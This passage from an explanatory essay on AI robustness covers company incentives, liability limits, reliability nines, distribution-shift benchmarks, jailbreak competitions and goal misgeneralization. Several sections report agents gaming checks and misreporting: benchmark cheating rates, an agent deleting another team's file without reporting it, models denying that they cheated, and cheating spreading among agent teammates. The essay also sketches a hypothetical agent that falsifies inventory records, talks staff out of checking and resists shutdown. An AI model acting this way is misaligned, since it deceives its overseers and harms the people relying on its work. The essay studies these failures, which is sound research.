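The papers on human feedback explore better ways to train AI on people's judgments, especially where people struggle to judge its work. Multi-agent safety research deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. Research on controlling untrusted AIs is about limiting the damage a model could do if it were inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

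Robustness ranks third of the eleven categories, but its ten papers in 31 months amount to only about one per company every nine months. The category is also broad, including defenses against attackers, methods that stop a model from relying on patterns that won't hold elsewhere, and fail-safes such as a self-driving car's controlled stop.

Companies don't publish everything they do, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stand to gain from each kind of research. They found that reputation, regulation and usefulness all give companies reason to work on robustness. Microsoft's Bing chatbot hurt the company's reputation soon after launch by threatening users under the name Sydney, which a more robust system would have avoided. Regulators may demand strong evidence of reliability for surgical robots, driverless cars and military systems. Robustness also lets a company sell AI for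 work in which mistakes are expensive. It can lower peak performance, because a system that has to handle more kinds of input becomes more conservative, but Delaney and colleagues think this will often be worthwhile. They consider robustness work key to commercializing AI further.

They add that robustness research is especially likely to stay secret, because publishing a defense can help attackers get around it. The field may therefore be even less neglected than the number of papers suggests. This inference is reasonable for the three companies' own products, but other developers can't copy a defense they have never seen, and outsiders can't check whether it works. If a catastrophe could start with any of a dozen developers, secret research at three of them leaves much of the problem unsolved.

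Delaney and colleagues also expected slow progress without outside funding in multi-agent safety, new kinds of AI that would be safer by design, and simple models built to reproduce dangerous behavior for study. When several companies' systems interact badly, it may be unclear whose system is to blame, which weakens pressure from customers and regulators. Critch worries most about failures of this kind.

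*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, and added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. It classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as safety or reliability research, with the help of a language model. The companies' work was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers.

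The period after release matters for robustness because that is when a model is used in conditions its developer didn't choose. Strauss and colleagues point out that even tests meant to imitate real use draw on failures researchers already know about. Companies have logs of how their models behave in new conditions, but little reason to publish evidence that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. The 4% figure is rough because it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, and a company can fix a problem without writing a paper about it. There were also signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, which would make paper counts a poorer guide to what they do.

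The features companies build into their products are more direct evidence. Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust by training it on images that an attacker has altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, noted that the method also lowered accuracy on ordinary images and made training considerably more expensive. For these reasons, companies left it out of most image classifiers in real use, even though they knew it would make the classifiers more robust.

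### Self-driving cars

A car without a driver has to cope with nearly everything that happens on the road, so its developer must make it robust to stay in the business. Even a familiar object like a stop sign can appear in many forms. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the sign may be tilted or partly hidden. A car should also ignore a stop sign on someone's shirt, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. At the time, models trained on enormous amounts of driving data still could not handle rare situations reliably.

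The technology has since improved greatly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over the same distance in the same cities, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about 3, which is 95% fewer. They had 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers. These figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

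Waymo makes this comparison itself, but it uses federally required crash reports that other researchers can examine. Police records miss many crashes between human drivers. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious ones, which probably understates its advantage there. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates had called an earlier release of the company's data incomplete. The reduction is still too large to dismiss, and Waymo achieved it in order to sell rides.

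Some of this reliability comes from keeping conditions familiar. Waymo chooses which cities to enter and when, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. A company that limits where its product is used needs less OOD robustness to reach a given level of safety. Developers of general-purpose AI agents are less able to do this, since they sell agents to people who will use them for almost anything.

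In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. In this unfamiliar situation, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it added to her injuries.

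California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An unusual accident can cost a company far more than the damages it owes the victim, so companies have a strong reason to prepare for such accidents.

This incentive works because a crash is visible, investigators can usually tell whose car was involved, and a large company could pay for the damage from even a terrible crash. The developer also survives to correct the software in every other car. An AI catastrophe might differ in all these respects.

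Commercial incentives can fail to make products safe even where accidents are highly visible. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### Harm greater than a company's assets

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed one limit of the incentive in 1986. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so if an accident would already bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident could be. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for people too poor to pay what a court orders.

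Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion can take a robustness measure that costs $50 million. The measure would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a difference of 0.00009. Society's expected loss falls by

0.00009 × $10 trillion = $900 million,

which is 18 times the cost. The company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss falls by

0.00009 × $500 billion = $45 million.

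The measure costs the company $5 million more than it saves, so the company declines.

The same company would have paid for earlier improvements. The next table assumes that every tenfold reduction in risk costs $50 million.

| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Company's expected saving | Society's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $4.5 billion | $90 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $450 million | $9 billion |
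| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $45 million | $900 million |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | $4.5 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | $450,000 | $9 million |

The company stops at a risk of 1 in 10,000, whereas society would want it to continue to 1 in 1 million. Critch's premise is mostly right in this example, because the company removes 99% of the original risk without outside help. But two more improvements would cost $100 million in total and save society another $990 million, and the company has no financial reason to make them.

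The company's incentive is weaker still if it might escape blame. If a court would hold it liable only half the time, the $50 million measure saves it $22.5 million. Other motives strengthen the incentive. Extinction would kill the company's managers too, and investors who own shares in the whole economy would lose much more than their stake in one company. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies in their study were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They left this motive out of their analysis because its effect on research priorities was unclear, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

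A richer company has more to lose, and one worth about $556 billion would break even on the precaution. However, no amount of growth would make a company pay for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect damages. Governments could close part of the gap for smaller disasters by requiring insurance, or close it directly by ordering companies to take the precaution.

### Nines of reliability

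Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the general formula, in which p is the probability of success and k is the number of nines:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

Each additional nine of reliability cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. In the liability example, the company stops at four nines, but society would want six.

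A reliability figure such as "four nines" (99.99%) is meaningless without a period or a unit of use. A machine with 99.99% reliability per day fails about once every 27 years, but a million copies of an AI agent with the same reliability have about 100 failures a day in total.

For most technologies, people accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level of existential risk is acceptable, because humanity can't recover from even one such failure. They also argue that the value of each additional nine of reliability doesn't decline steeply. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is constant, one more nine makes civilization last ten times as long on average. Raising yearly reliability from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example, increases the average time until catastrophe from 1,000 years to 10,000.

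In the liability example, by contrast, each nine was worth only a tenth as much as the one before, because the example puts a fixed price on a single disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument assumes that the improvement lasts and that nothing else ends civilization first. Suppose other causes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilization each year. Reducing the annual risk from AI from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 then extends civilization's average survival from 5,000 years to about 9,100. One more nine extends it only to about 9,900. Additional nines are therefore most valuable while AI is the largest risk.

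Hendrycks and Mazeika's claim that no level is acceptable makes more sense if it means that society should keep paying for reliability long after a company would stop. Taken literally, it would rule out every system with any chance of causing extinction, but they say that real systems can't reach zero risk and recommend continually adding nines. If the disaster in the liability example also prevented the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate, and each life were valued at only one dollar, society would want nine nines.

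Nobody can confirm that much reliability by running a system and waiting for failures. If a system runs for n years without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly chance of failure is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without a failure. Running 300,000 copies for one year would be equivalent only if they failed independently, but copies of one model share weaknesses.

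This creates a commercial problem in addition to limited liability. A company that improves its reliability from 99.99% to 99.999% probably had no accidents before and has none after. Its customers can't see the improvement they are paying for, and a competitor that skips the work can charge less.

### Neglected parts of a crowded field

Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. They describe the ratings as rough estimates that would change as research continued. Five of the problems illustrate the range of ratings.

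| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| OOD detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency (including interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

According to the post that Hendrycks co-wrote, the scores reflect that adversarial robustness is important, because a superintelligent system would have to be highly reliable to be safe, but not neglected, because many researchers already work on it. One paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on OOD detection had only a little over 1,000.

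The list has no separate entry for robustness to rare accidents. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's criteria, such an entry would probably score high on neglectedness, because they expect too little work on problems that mainly concern rare events with enormous consequences, and on problems whose harm is spread across society.

According to Hendrycks, even research on adversarial robustness neglected some problems. Academics rarely studied large systems because they lacked the computing power. Few researchers prepared for very large attacks or for methods that defenders hadn't anticipated. In OOD detection, text received less attention than images, and few people studied anomalies disguised by an adversary.

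In the earlier invented example, the robustness field has 5,000 researchers. With k = 10, one more researcher adds 10 / 5,000 = 0.002. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 study extreme situations, and this work accounts for a fifth of the field's importance, so k = 2. One more researcher there adds 2 / 50 = 0.04, or 20 times as much.

The advantage of joining the smaller group shrinks if ordinary robustness research also helps in extreme situations. If a tenth of the other researchers' work carries over, the equivalent of 545 researchers are working on extreme situations, and one more adds about 0.0037. If more than about 19% carries over, joining the smaller group is no better than joining the field in general. So one can share Critch's low opinion of the whole field and still think highly of some work within it, if that work overlaps little with what companies already pay for.

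Businesses have since begun to fill one of the gaps that Hendrycks described. The security startup Gray Swan runs competitions in which members of the public try to break leading models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most robust model and 11.4% against the least robust. An academic group could hardly have tested large models on this scale in 2022.

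Persistent attackers are still a problem. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 50 has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Cheating agents

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats when it satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected both count as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that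 another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The published rates in December 2026 included the following. The last column converts them into nines.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Nines of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.7 |
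| SpaceX's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.2 |

The best results suggest that developers can greatly reduce how often agents fake their work, a failure that customers notice and have every reason to object to. This fits Critch's expectation that companies will deal with such problems themselves. But the highest rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest, even though all the companies sell agents and face the same kind of pressure. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If a serious accident can begin with any widely used model, the risk depends more on the least careful developer than on the most careful one.

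Spreading good methods to other developers may then be the neglected work. A researcher might add much more by publishing a method that any developer could use than by joining the leading company to reduce cheating further. Public scores could also strengthen developers' incentive to reduce cheating, since customers can now compare models on a failure they would otherwise discover only after buying.

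A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In July 2026, all five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Working in a team can also change an agent's behavior. In 17 experiments on 20,111 agents across six frontier models, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat (Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated.

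Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, at 70% compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. A company that tests agents only one at a time would miss this. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on multi-agent safety, and Vaid's results show that this gap matters for the reliability of products companies already sell.

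### AI systems that do safety research

Companies may also be able to automate some of this work. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with much more safety research over time. They cited OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, as an early example. They thought AI companies were especially well placed to use AI this way because they often have more advanced models than they have released. Much robustness research looks suitable for automation, since a benchmark provides a score and agents can test many ways of improving it.

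The effect on neglectedness depends on whether agents assist researchers or replace them. If agents make everyone in a field ten times as productive, a newcomer's contribution grows tenfold along with the field's total effort, so under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule one more person still adds k / R. If agents instead work on their own and add the equivalent of 450 researchers to a field of 50, one more person adds k / 500 instead of k / 50.

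Agents that work alone need a reliable way to tell whether they have succeeded. They can use a benchmark score, but an agent might raise it by cheating, as agents did in Gray Swan's tests.

Rare, extreme failures leave almost no record to learn from, so companies neglect them and research on them is hard to automate. A realistic simulation of such failures, or a test that predicts them from milder failures, would give companies and their AI agents something to measure. Building one could be worth much more than another small gain on an existing benchmark, because AI agents could then do most of the remaining work.

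## Does robustness improve by itself as models become more capable?

AI companies compete to improve their models' general abilities. If more capable models also cope better with unfamiliar conditions, this competition will make AI more robust even if nobody works on robustness directly, and a dedicated researcher will add little. Methods that raise robustness by raising general ability would also speed up AI development, on top of any effect on release dates. If robustness doesn't follow from general ability, companies will get it only by working on it deliberately, so there is less reason to expect, as Critch does, that they will take care of it. Researchers could then also make systems safer without making them more powerful.

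### Accuracy on the line

The older evidence comes mostly from image classifiers and suggests that robustness improves by itself as models become more capable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on ordinary and shifted data. Many of the models sorted small photographs into ten categories. All of these could be expected to lose some accuracy on new photographs that other researchers had collected in nearly the same way, but those that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the new one. A straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. The fit was almost as close for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Decades-old methods fell on the same line as modern neural networks, and more data or longer training only moved a model along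 it. A theoretical bound based on the distance between the two distributions would have allowed far more scatter.

The line is straight on a stretched scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a shift costs every model half a standard deviation on this scale:

| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Errors after the shift for each ordinary error |
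|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 4.8 |

More accurate models are also more accurate after the shift, and they lose fewer percentage points. But the shift multiplies their errors by a larger factor. In this example, a company that estimates its failure rate from ordinary tests underestimates it by a larger factor as its model improves, which matters most in work that requires very high reliability.

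Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find breast cancer in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital not included in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

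*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can together make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. The sheep-and-goat classifier is an extreme case. Its background rule is 5 points more accurate than the shape rule in training but 70 points less accurate on the farm.

### Effective robustness

Because ordinary and shifted accuracy usually rise together, a better score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that removes this effect. They fitted a curve β to models without special robustness training, so β(a) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose ordinary accuracy is a. The effective robustness of a model f is

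ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary data and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data. If a model gets 66% on shifted data and its ordinary accuracy predicts 60%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose the developer made the 66% model by modifying one that got 70% on the shifted data. The new model is above the curve, but the modification lowered shifted accuracy by 4 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure this change, which they call relative robustness. They found this pattern in networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes. On one test with neighboring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for a common type of network the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points.

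Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. The models classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard labeled collection. Most robustness methods of the time gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several of these natural shifts, and it usually helped only a little. Some models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million images from a different source fell slightly below the curve.

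*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined training methods designed to carry over to new settings. Researchers had tested these methods on different datasets and networks, which made the published results hard to compare. When carefully implemented and tested under the same conditions on seven datasets, ordinary training performed as well as the best specialized methods. Part of the difficulty is choosing a method's settings, because developers won't have examples from the new environment to tune them on before deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for making this choice.

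These comparisons suggest that much of the research hadn't improved on ordinary training, which supports Critch's low rating of the field, though for a different reason from his. Specialized methods can do better when researchers know which feature is misleading, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. But a general-purpose system will encounter many shifts where nobody has identified the misleading feature in advance.

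### Capabilities externalities

Safety research can increase a model's general abilities as a side effect, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or its operators lose control. So when a method raises both a safety score and general ability, its effect on total risk is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, making models safer than they would have become by default.

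They illustrate this with OOD detection, plotting how well image classifiers detect anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better. If a method only raises accuracy, the model's detection improves no more than this trend predicts. But the plot also shows that detection can improve without much change in accuracy. The reasoning is the same as for effective robustness. If a method raises a detection score from 80 to 86, but the gain in accuracy would have raised it to 84 anyway, only the other 2 points improve the balance.

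Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report a method's effect on general ability along with its effect on safety. In a later post, Hendrycks asks of every research area how much general progress would help with the problem, and how much solving the problem would help general progress. The answers can favor a narrower goal, such as honesty instead of truthfulness. Teaching a model more facts can make it more truthful, but it also makes it more capable. Honesty, meaning that a model asserts only what it holds to be true, doesn't require extra knowledge.

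Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without them, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. If they are right about the rest of the field, there is also a limit to how much harm safety research can do by advancing capabilities. If companies would have reached the same level of capability a month later, a safety researcher who gets there first has brought it forward by only a month.

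Benchmark results can also fail to show whether robustness research leads to the earlier releases that worry Critch. Better handling of rare situations might barely change a self-driving system's average accuracy but still determine whether a company can put the cars on the road.

### Robustness tests that measure general ability

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), Hendrycks and others later checked how closely existing safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat-trained language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum accounted for about 71% of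 the variation, and they used it as a capabilities score.

They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the ranks match exactly, and −100% means they are reversed. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. For image models, the researchers measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

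| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Inferences from text, chosen to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with stronger changes to words | 45.8% |
| RMS calibration error (language) | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
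| GCG | Jailbreaks found by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| PGD | Tiny image changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written and refined by a language model | −42.8% |

Higher scores mean more safety in every row, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less robust.

ImageNet-A shows how a robustness test can become a test of ability. It consists of photographs that one particular network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this network scored close to chance, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. Better models no longer make the old network's mistakes. General progress doesn't give the same protection against an attacker who calculates new changes to the input for each new model, and even Go programs far stronger than any human have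 lost to opponents that exploited their weaknesses. Jailbreaks are a different problem because they work by getting a model to comply, and greater ability doesn't make a model more likely to refuse.

The negative figures call for some caution. The PGD result comes from 63 networks trained to resist such attacks. That training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so the correlation partly reflects a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in how developers trained the networks. The language results cover only 26 models from 2024 or earlier. Among these, more capable models were not more resistant to jailbreaks, but the results cannot show that greater ability weakened their resistance.

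The result can also depend on the metric. Language models' accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1% with RMS calibration error, but 95.5% with the Brier score, another common measure of calibration. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve it just by answering more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues note that early researchers on image corruption used metrics that controlled for ability, but later work moved away from them.

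### Easy questions asked many times

Language models have since become much harder to fool with misleading text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers once wrote that people outperformed every model tested, but they have now crossed out that claim.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that might use other names, a different order or a slightly changed picture. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a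 family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

The last column below shows how often a model would manage this if it failed at random, at its average rate, on every try.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
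| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. That is much higher than it would be if they failed at random, because their failures cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall across all models came from questions that a model missed on all six tries. A developer can find such a failure by asking the question once, but must first think of the question. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, so testing the original question gives limited assurance about its variants.

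Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Checking one company's model with another's would often miss this kind of error.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to correct them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistent score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. People, by contrast, were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and logic in a larger pool of candidate questions. An operator who judges which tasks are safe for a model by how easy people find them would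 therefore often be wrong.

The failure rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. The researchers didn't test people on variants or repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

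The questions were also selected in a similar way to ImageNet-A's images, so future models may stop making these mistakes, as happened with ImageNet-A. Claude Fable's consistent score already rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Reliability on easy questions seems to improve with general ability, though it reaches high levels later than single-try accuracy does.

### Agents that use tools

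A mistake can do more damage when an AI agent acts on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did general research tasks using web pages and files, and handled simulated customer service for an airline. The researchers made some of the agents' tools fail, changed the format of data, and reworded instructions without changing their meaning. They divided accuracy under each disturbance by ordinary accuracy, so an agent whose success rate fell from 80% to 72% scored 0.9.

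Most models scored close to the maximum of 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Many still had trouble with reworded requests, and the newest models were only modestly better. This is strange, since a failed tool seems a more serious problem than "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". However, both tool disturbances were fairly simple, and agents in real use will encounter others.

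Over the two years, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which also includes how consistently agents behave and how well they predict their own success. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their behavior varies more between runs.

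Part of this lag follows from how they define consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. An agent can therefore become less consistent by learning to do a task it could never do before. Its score would return to 1 if it improved until it always succeeded. The lag is most worrying when an agent succeeds often enough for people to rely on it but still fails unpredictably.

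Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, although Ren and colleagues had found that one measure of it barely correlated with capability. Both results can be true if developers deliberately trained for calibration, which Rabanser and colleagues think is likely. But agents didn't get noticeably better at telling which of their research tasks they had failed, and some of the newest got worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an operator decide which results to check. A system that is supposed to stop and ask for help in unfamiliar conditions has to recognize when it is likely to fail, so better calibration alone isn't enough.

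### How long an improvement lasts

When a kind of robustness rises with general ability, a method designed to improve it provides a temporary lead. Suppose ordinary accuracy rises from 90% to 95% in a year. Accuracy under the half-deviation shift described above then rises from about 78% to 87% without any special effort. A method that adds 6 points at the start of the year reaches the accuracy that general progress would have reached about eight months later. It reduces existential risk only if it prevents a dangerous failure during those eight months, or if it still helps once models have improved.

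As models become more capable, they are most likely to improve automatically on fixed sets of difficult examples, on trick questions in text, and at avoiding slips in step-by-step reasoning. Resistance to attackers, basic visual perception and the ability to recognize their own failures have lagged behind. Ordinary accuracy does not predict how well a model will handle a shift such as moving from one hospital to another, so developers have to test each model in the new setting.

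A method that addresses a problem lagging behind capabilities can remain useful until someone else solves that problem, which may happen quickly if customers notice it. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models weren't more resistant to jailbreaks, yet the most robust model in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition withstood nearly every attempt. Research is therefore likely to stay useful longest if it addresses failures that neither general progress nor commercial pressure would fix. Failure on a variant that 15 of 18 models get wrong might be an example, since companies don't lose customers over mistakes their competitors also make.

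## Keeping abilities and keeping goals in new situations

More capable models tend to stay competent in a wider range of situations, but a competent system can still pursue a goal that nobody intended. *2-D Robustness* (Vladimir Mikulik, 2019) therefore separates capability robustness, which is staying competent in new situations whatever the goal, from goal robustness, which is continuing to pursue the intended goal in those situations. An ordinary test measures only how well a system does what its designers wanted, so a low score after a distributional shift doesn't show whether the system lost its competence or stopped pursuing the intended goal.

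### Four combinations of competence and goal

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI agent to keep its pharmacy stocked. During training, the number of boxes recorded in the database always matched the number on the shelves, so the agent could have learned to keep either number high. Then the main supplier closes, and the agent faces its first shortage.

| | Keeps the intended goal (full shelves) | Pursues another goal (a high number in the database) |
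|---|---|---|
| Stays competent | Finds another supplier | Records deliveries that never arrived and talks the staff out of checking |
| Loses competence | Keeps ordering from the closed supplier | Records false deliveries in the wrong format, so the database rejects them |

An agent that loses its competence leaves the shelves empty whatever its goal, and the pharmacists soon notice. An agent that competently falsifies the database also leaves the shelves empty, but it works against anyone who might find out. Mikulik thought the second kind of failure more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable agent might prevent people from shutting it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. People might be safer if a system with the wrong goal became completely confused in new situations.

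A simple model shows when extra competence helps. Suppose a system stays competent after a shift with probability c and keeps its intended goal with probability g, independently of each other. Competent pursuit of the intended goal brings a benefit B, competent pursuit of another goal does harm H, and an incompetent system achieves nothing. The expected value is

c × [gB − (1 − g)H].

More competence raises this value only if g is greater than H / (B + H). If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the system must have more than a 99% chance of keeping its goal. If that chance is only 95%, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the expected value from −2 to −3.6, in units of the benefit.

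But incompetence is also harmful when a system drives a car or runs a chemical plant. If an incompetent system causes an accident whose harm is nine times the benefit, g only has to exceed 90%, so more competence is worth having when g is 95%. Capability robustness is therefore most clearly valuable where accidents are the main danger. Where people mainly fear an agent they can't stop, the value of capability robustness depends on how sure they are of the agent's goal.

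### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate experimentally that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Their best-known environment is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin.

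The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still crossed the levels skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. The same ambiguity would arise for the sheep-and-goat classifier if every sheep in its training images stood on pasture.

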